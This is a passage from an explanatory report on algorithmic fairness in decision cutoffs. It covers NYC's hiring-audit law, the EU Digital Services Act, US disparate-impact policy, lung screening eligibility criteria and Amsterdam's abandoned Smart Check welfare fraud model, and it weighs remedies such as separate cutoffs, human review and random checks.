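Article 4a also does not require organizations to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. An organization that prefers not to know about a gap can choose not to use the permission.

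### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. No particular result makes the tool unlawful under this law.

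If the software selects applicants, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses.

Suppose 10,000 people from each of the two groups with bell-shaped scores described earlier apply for jobs, and the employer interviews only those who score above 2:

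| | Higher group | Lower group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (what the audit reports) | 5,500 | 4,500 | 0.82 |
| Above the employer's cutoff (who gets an interview) | 400 | 230 | 0.57 |

The published ratio of 0.82 satisfies the four-fifths rule. A rejected applicant who reads the audit would not learn that the ratio for interviews is 0.57.

The median is useful as a common yardstick because employers who buy the same software set different cutoffs. But an auditor could also report the results at several cutoffs, and some already do.

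#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the median test reveals some gaps.

Missing data make even these ratios uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all the unknown applicants had belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had been divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28 percent of the ratios would have been below 0.8.

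An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, and the pool may include few or none of that employer's applicants. When there are too few real records, the law allows test data. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, so they contain no information about how the software treats people.

#### Who complies

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools do. Under the city's definition, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in a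 decision, the most important factor, or able to override the others, so an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can skip the audit.

Employers with bad audit results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

New York City did little to check compliance with Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about the law went to the wrong place. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according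 to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has scored them.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm carries out audits under the law, so it has a commercial interest in stronger enforcement. The department that enforces the law now has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still use the median.

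### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, any online service large enough to have reporting duties must describe how it uses automated moderation and publish indicators of the moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language.

The EU has 24 official languages, and Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish and Hindi are not among them. A platform can therefore meet this duty without publishing anything about errors in Arabic like those BSR found at Meta. The duty also doesn't cover dialects, so good results for standard German could hide poor ones for Swiss German.

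The Act doesn't define an error rate either. If a platform counts only the removals it reversed after an appeal, it misses every mistake that users didn't contest. If it counts only wrongful removals, software that detects almost no hate speech in a language will look excellent, as Qwen3Guard did in Hindi.

The largest platforms also have to assess their "systemic risks" every year, including risks to free expression and to the right not to face discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems contribute to these risks and account for regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment could examine how moderation affects Arabic speakers in Europe. The platforms then have to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on these steps. They may remove confidential information from the published reports, and the Act doesn't explicitly require them to disclose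 their cutoffs.

Platforms must also carry out a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It is doubtful whether a lower cutoff counts as a feature. In any case, the assessments concern risks within the EU, so they would not have had to cover how Meta's lower cutoff affected users in Ramallah.

For AI built into these platforms, the European Union starts its supervision under the AI Act from the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act. How much either law reveals about cutoffs will therefore depend largely on how closely regulators read the platforms' reports.

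### The American retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, which left those workers to sue on their own. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations against unintentional racial discrimination by organizations that receive its funds, such as police departments. Housing and credit regulators have taken similar steps.

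The repeal matters for systems other than hiring software. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce such funding rules, so only the government could enforce them. A person selected by a police department using a biased score can still sue under the same statute for deliberate discrimination, but a neutral cutoff is rarely evidence of it.

#### The arguments

The Justice Department argues that liability for statistical gaps pushes employers toward discrimination, because an employer who fears a lawsuit may hire by race to make the numbers match. It also argues that the Constitution restricts the government's power to encourage this. Its June 2026 opinion, quoted by Knappenberger (2026) in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, concludes that the law should reach only practices showing "a significant likelihood of intentional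 discrimination". Under the opinion, employers could offer weaker justifications, and workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that any alternative they propose would serve the employer equally well.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how disparate impact cases work and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The SEPTA case supports them, because a rule that demanded proportional results would have barred a running test that so few women passed.

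The Justice Department has a point about incentives, though. The appeals court's two rulings in that case were three years apart, and a cautious employer might adjust its hiring numbers to avoid years in court. How often employers do this is an empirical question that the legal argument doesn't settle. The statute already forbids separate cutoffs by race or sex, so the most obvious way to adjust the numbers is illegal.

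#### What private suits and state laws still cover

Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. The leading case about software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company, rejected him for more than 100 jobs and discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. New York's audits leave out age, among other characteristics.

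Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, also describes a suit against the hiring-software company Eightfold AI under the federal credit-reporting law. If the plaintiffs win, job applicants may gain the right to see and dispute their scores. That would address a basic weakness of private suits: few rejected applicants know that a score or cutoff was involved.

Several states have gone the other way from the federal government:

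- Illinois has forbidden employers since January 2026 to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
- California's employment rules have explicitly covered automated decisions since October 2025. They treat an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports growing pressure from state regulators.
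- New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in December 2025 that extend beyond employment to housing and lending.

These laws protect only people in those states, and the federal government may challenge them. The April 2025 order required the attorney general to consider whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state rules on disparate impact.

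## What can be done when a test finds a gap

New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the gaps their auditors find, but not to close them. An organization that wants to close a gap can move the cutoff, measure something else, set separate cutoffs for different groups, send doubtful cases to another kind of check, select some people at random, or drop the rule. Each option has drawbacks, which often fall on people who don't benefit from the change.

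### Moving the cutoff

The best-measured example is lung cancer screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts, recommends CT scans for smokers at high risk of the disease because a large trial found that screening cut lung cancer deaths by about a fifth. Being screened helps people, so the rule mainly harms smokers with cancer who don't qualify.

Under the panel's 2013 criteria, people qualified if they were 55 to 80 years old, had at least 30 pack-years of smoking, and still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year means smoking a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year. In 2021 the panel lowered the minimum age to 50 and the minimum smoking history to 20 pack-years, partly to reduce racial disparities.

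Two research teams applied these criteria to smokers in the same long-running study of adults in the southern United States. *Health disparity for black people exists within lung screening guidelines* (VUMC News, 2019) reports the result for the 2013 criteria. In *Pack-Year Smoking History* (2024), Potter, Xu and colleagues tested the 2021 criteria and an alternative that requires 20 years of smoking, regardless of cigarettes per day, instead of 20 pack-years.

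| Criteria | Black patients with lung cancer who qualify | White patients with lung cancer who qualify | Black smokers without lung cancer who qualify | White smokers without lung cancer who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 32% | 56% | – | – |
| 2021 | 58% | 74% | 36% | 50% |
| 20 years of smoking | 85% | 82% | 71% | 62% |

The 2021 revision narrowed the gap among cancer patients from 24 to 16 percentage points, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 0.57 to 0.78. The Black-to-white ratio for being left out also rose, from about 1.5 to 1.6, which indicates a wider disparity by that measure, as Scanlan's paradox predicts. But the revision did reduce the disparity, because Black patients gained 26 points and white patients gained 18.

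Other studies found less progress, partly because they included people without lung cancer. *Analysis of Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening by Race* (Pinheiro, Groner and colleagues, 2022) covered 14,285 current and former smokers. The revision narrowed the gap in eligibility from 8.1 to 5.7 points, but after adjustment for income, education, residential segregation and other factors, the gap only narrowed from 12.7 to 12.2 points. In the clinic population in *Lung cancer screening among people with HIV, 2018-2023*, eligibility rose from 5 to 14 percent among Black patients and from 11 to 23 percent among white patients, so the ratio improved but the gap grew from 6 to 9 points. The figures for people who developed cancer are more informative, because a smoker who never gets lung cancer loses little by not qualifying.

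Moving a cutoff also changes only who is eligible. About a fifth of eligible Americans actually get screened.

In a fraud check, an agency would usually raise the cutoff to avoid investigating honest people. This can reduce wrongful investigations in every group but make the ratio between the groups' rates more unequal, as in the earlier example of the two bell curves. The agency should therefore decide in advance whether it wants fewer wrongful investigations or more equal rates across groups.

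### Measuring something else

The smoking criteria left a gap because pack-years give equal weight to smoking duration and cigarettes per day, although duration predicts lung cancer better. In the southern study, the typical Black patient with lung cancer had smoked 12 cigarettes a day for 43 years, or about 26 pack-years. The typical white patient had smoked 20 a day for 45 years, or 45 pack-years.

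In this study, replacing pack-years with years of smoking removed the gap among cancer patients, which lowering the cutoff had not done, but it also made many more people eligible. Based on the study's totals, the new rule would add about 31 eligible Black smokers for each additional Black cancer patient it included, compared with about 16 per patient under the 2021 criteria. Scans can lead to false alarms, further tests and unnecessary treatment. Potter and colleagues reply that many of the newly eligible people are at high risk of cancer later, which is a fair point but doesn't remove these harms.

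A larger study supports the change. Consultant360's *Retrospective VA Cohort Study Links Smoking Duration Criteria* (2026) reports that among 960,770 US veterans, the 2021 criteria missed 17.1 percent of lung cancers, while a duration rule missed 7.5 percent. The duration rule also raised the share of veterans who qualified from 45.6 to 59.4 percent.

Adding features is another option. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem gives a reason to expect that a more detailed rule can be both more accurate and fairer, though it doesn't identify which features to add. Adding features also requires collecting more personal data and makes the rule harder for people to check. The Task Force has so far declined to recommend statistical risk models for lung screening, partly out of concern that they would make screening harder to introduce.

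Many organizations delete a feature that correlates with a group. This works only if the other features don't carry the same information. In Rotterdam's welfare model, other features did carry the same information about parents.

### Separate cutoffs for groups

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a more direct method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They leave the score unchanged and set a cutoff for each group so that chosen error rates match across groups. Under "equal opportunity", people who have the desired property, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, are equally likely to be selected in every group. "Equalized odds" adds the same requirement for people who lack the property.

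Each cutoff produces two error rates in each group. The organization can match one of these rates across groups by moving one group's cutoff. Matching both is harder if the score is more accurate for one group than for the other.

Suppose honest claimants' fraud scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, fraudulent claimants' scores average 2 in both groups, and each of these sets of scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

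| Rule | Honest claimants checked, A | Honest claimants checked, B | Fraud missed, A | Fraud missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 1.5 for everyone | 7% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Cutoff of 1.5 for A and 2 for B | 7% | 7% | 31% | 50% |
| Cutoff of 1.26 for A, with 35% of A's cases then dropped at random, and 2 for B | 7% | 7% | 50% | 50% |

The second rule protects honest people in group B but misses half the fraud there. The third equalizes both rates by making the check worse for group A, which helps nobody in group B. Hardt and his coauthors see an advantage in this, because the organization is worse off when its score works badly for one group and so has a reason to improve it. A bank that loses money on bad predictions has that incentive, but it is weaker for a public agency that doesn't measure the fraud it misses.

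Separate cutoffs can also have the unexpected result of excluding people who would benefit more than others who qualify. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that estimates how many days of life a smoker would gain from lung screening. Among current and former smokers aged 50 to 80, a single minimum gain of 16.2 days would select 27 percent of African Americans, 20 percent of white people, 9 percent of Asian Americans and 7 percent of Hispanic people. To select 36 percent of every group, the minimum would have to be 12.4 days for African Americans, 9.5 for white people, 5.6 for Asian Americans and 5.2 for Hispanic people. Under those cutoffs, a Hispanic person who stood to gain 6 days would qualify while an African American who stood to gain 12 would not.

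Earlier researchers had proposed separate cutoffs to help African Americans. Aldrich, Blot and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers*, considered a minimum of 20 pack-years for African Americans and 30 for white people. Among 55-year-old current smokers with lung cancer, this would have raised the share of African Americans who qualified from 32 to 49 percent, closer to the 57 percent of white patients who qualified.

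These two results are compatible. Pack-years are a raw measurement that understates the risk of people who smoke lightly for a long time, so a lower cutoff for African Americans partly corrects the measurement. The days-of-life estimate is supposed to include that correction already, so separate cutoffs on it give different treatment to people who would benefit equally. Before setting separate cutoffs, an auditor should check whether people just above the common cutoff are alike in both groups.

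The law may forbid separate cutoffs for different groups even where they would make a rule more accurate. They treat people differently because of their group, which bans on direct discrimination prohibit. In the United States, Title VII bans separate cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, and a public agency that used race would also face the Constitution's strict limits on racial classification. EU law lets an agency defend a neutral rule as appropriate and necessary, but it allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination by ethnic origin. Separate cutoffs also require the organization to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and often it doesn't.

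### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to close a gap without using group membership at the moment of decision. Its welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which benefit applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation and published their findings in June 2025.

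#### The design

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found errors. It hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

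The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each feature contributes to a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set the cutoff at 0.56.

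A council of benefit recipients and their advocates reviewed the plans and asked the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that using personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some features the council had objected to, including age, but continued.

#### The first test

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

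The caseworkers had a different bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Few agencies measure the errors of the people their software is meant to replace. Without comparing the caseworkers' errors with the model's, the city could not have known whether the model would make things better or worse.

How bad the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

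| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but the measure doesn't show what share of people with correct applications are flagged. If 90 of 100 people in a group have errors in their applications and the model flags the other 10, only 10 percent of the group is wrongly flagged, but that includes everyone with a correct application.

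#### Reweighting

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western and 100 Western applicants, and investigators thought 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western applicants were worth investigating. If each of those 60 counts as about 0.83 of a case and each of those 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute 50. The remaining 40 non-Western applicants count as 1.25 each and the remaining 60 Western applicants as about 0.83, so those totals are also 50. A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with a need for investigation. Nationality is not an input when the model scores someone, which makes this method easier to defend in law than separate cutoffs.

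On the test data, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had corrected only for nationality and had not looked at parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal results for smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. This is the subgroup problem that Kearns and colleagues described.

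#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias had reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations increased, but each was about as likely to find a problem as before.

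The city's account differs. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's research, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. During the pilot the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, according to Lighthouse Reports, so there were no parallel caseworker decisions to help determine this.

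The pilot was also small. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15 percent of everyone, a 22 percent difference would mean that about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. It was therefore reasonable for the city to call the gap between women and men "inconclusive" and for the journalists to report that it was there.

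The increase in investigations has a simpler explanation. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of people. If exactly half the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 percent. A real probability of 56 percent would correspond to a score of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher cutoff might not have removed the new bias, whose cause nobody has established.

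#### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimated the cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

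Smart Check is evidence that a correction which works on past cases may not work on new ones. It is weaker evidence that fair scoring is impossible, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. The city discovered the problem through a limited pilot rather than through ten years of home visits like those in the student grant case.

### Human review

Organizations often answer criticism of a cutoff by saying that a person makes the final decision. Amsterdam built more human review into Smart Check than most. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the system, describes three steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

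This makes a wrongful refusal less likely, but the second step, the investigation, is the harm that the city wanted to spread evenly, and only the first step could spare an applicant from it. Staff could still ask for an investigation of applications the model didn't flag, which gave the city some chance of catching false negatives too. Many systems show reviewers only the cases that the rule selected, so reviewers can't find the people it missed.

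Human review can even create a gap where the software had none. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 harmless posts in each of two dialects. Reviewers who speak the first dialect clear 80 of them, while reviewers who only half understand the second clear 40. The platform then wrongly removes 20 posts in the first dialect and 60 in the second. At DUO, selection by hand widened an existing gap.

In the cases where people corrected a bad selection, they had relevant evidence that the first decision lacked and the authority to overrule it. This was true of the British local authorities that reclassified supposed adults as children and of the Meta staff who restored the Al-Shifa video. Both corrections came late, after officials had treated children as adults and after the video had been offline during the events it showed.

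Human review can correct a cutoff's errors if reviewers see the case before the harm occurs, have relevant information that the rule doesn't use, and have the time and freedom to disagree. The Patriot crew, with one minute, and the Lavender officer, with 20 seconds, had too little time and, as far as anyone has reported, little independent evidence. An organization can test its reviewers by recording how often they overrule the software for each group and having a second team recheck a sample of their decisions and of the cases the software passed over.

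### A middle band

Review is more useful when it is reserved for doubtful cases. An organization can set two cutoffs, act without review on cases beyond one, take no action on cases beyond the other, and send everyone in between to a different check. Shops use a challenge age in a similar way, asking for ID when a customer's age is in doubt.

The city in the earlier example, which looked for empty flats by their water use, could do the same. Raising its cutoff from 20 to 30 liters a day would flag 24 more absent claimants and 155 more people who live where they say they do. The city could write to all 179 and ask for an explanation before sending inspectors. If the letters cleared four-fifths of the residents and wrongly cleared 4 absent claimants, inspectors would visit 31 residents instead of 155 and still find 20 of the 24 absent claimants.

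Half of the residents who got a letter would still be 70 or older, so the gap in selection would remain, but its consequence would be milder. The second check can also have a gap. If older people answer letters less often and the city treats a missing reply as suspicious, many of the visits will still go to them. An age check that requires a passport has the same problem for refugees, who may not have one.

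The band works only if the second check uses different evidence, unlike the automated appeal over the Al-Shifa video.

### Random checks

Unlike targeted checks, random checks can show how much misuse the rule misses, whether misuse is equally common in different groups, and whether the score still predicts anything. DUO's 2017 random sample cast doubt on the score's predictive value.

Random selection also spreads the burden. Fest, a researcher interviewed by Werkend NL (2022), recommends it as a simpler and fairer alternative to fraud algorithms, and cites Amsterdam police who search every tenth person to avoid ethnic profiling. Officers using this method don't choose which passers-by to search, but they still choose where to stand, so they could search every tenth person in one neighborhood and nobody in another.

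The price is fraud that targeted checks would have found, and it depends on how good the targeting is. Suppose an agency makes a tenth of its checks random and keeps the total the same:

| | DUO, 2014 | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Targeted checks that find a violation | 38.9% | 31.5% |
| Random checks that find a violation | 3.6% | 21% |
| Violations found, all checks targeted | 1,167 | 315 |
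| Violations found, a tenth of checks random | 1,061 | 305 |

If Rotterdam's targeted checks found violations 50 percent more often than random ones, which is one reading of the evaluation that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the city would have found about 3 percent fewer violations by making a tenth of its checks random. DUO would have found about 9 percent fewer with the same change. The real losses would probably be smaller, because an agency would replace its least promising targeted checks first.

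Random checks also burden honest people. If DUO made 300 random visits, about 289 would be to students who had done nothing wrong, compared with about 183 of 300 targeted visits. A letter or document check would be easier to justify for a random sample than a home search.

A small random share also takes a long time to produce enough data. At 300 visits a year, DUO would have needed more than eight years to reach the roughly 2,500 visits needed to compare groups reliably. An agency with a weak score gives up little by selecting a much larger share at random, and it also has the most to learn from doing so.

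### Dropping the rule

Some rules cannot be fixed because the feature is too weakly related to the property it is meant to indicate, as with height in an autonomous weapon. Removing only the height minimum would expose more children to attack, so the designers would have to stop the weapon from selecting people at all.

An agency that drops a fraud score because of a gap should at least apply the same test to the process it returns to. Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check and went back to its caseworkers, despite the bias it had found in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that stopping was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

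An agency could also check everyone. Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant until 2007. This leaves no gap in selection but intrudes on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. Clearer forms and early reminders would probably reduce honest mistakes more than deliberate fraud.

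De Zwart proposed that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a system would need the same tests, because it could overlook a whole group. But a false positive would only mean that someone gets an offer of help they can't use.
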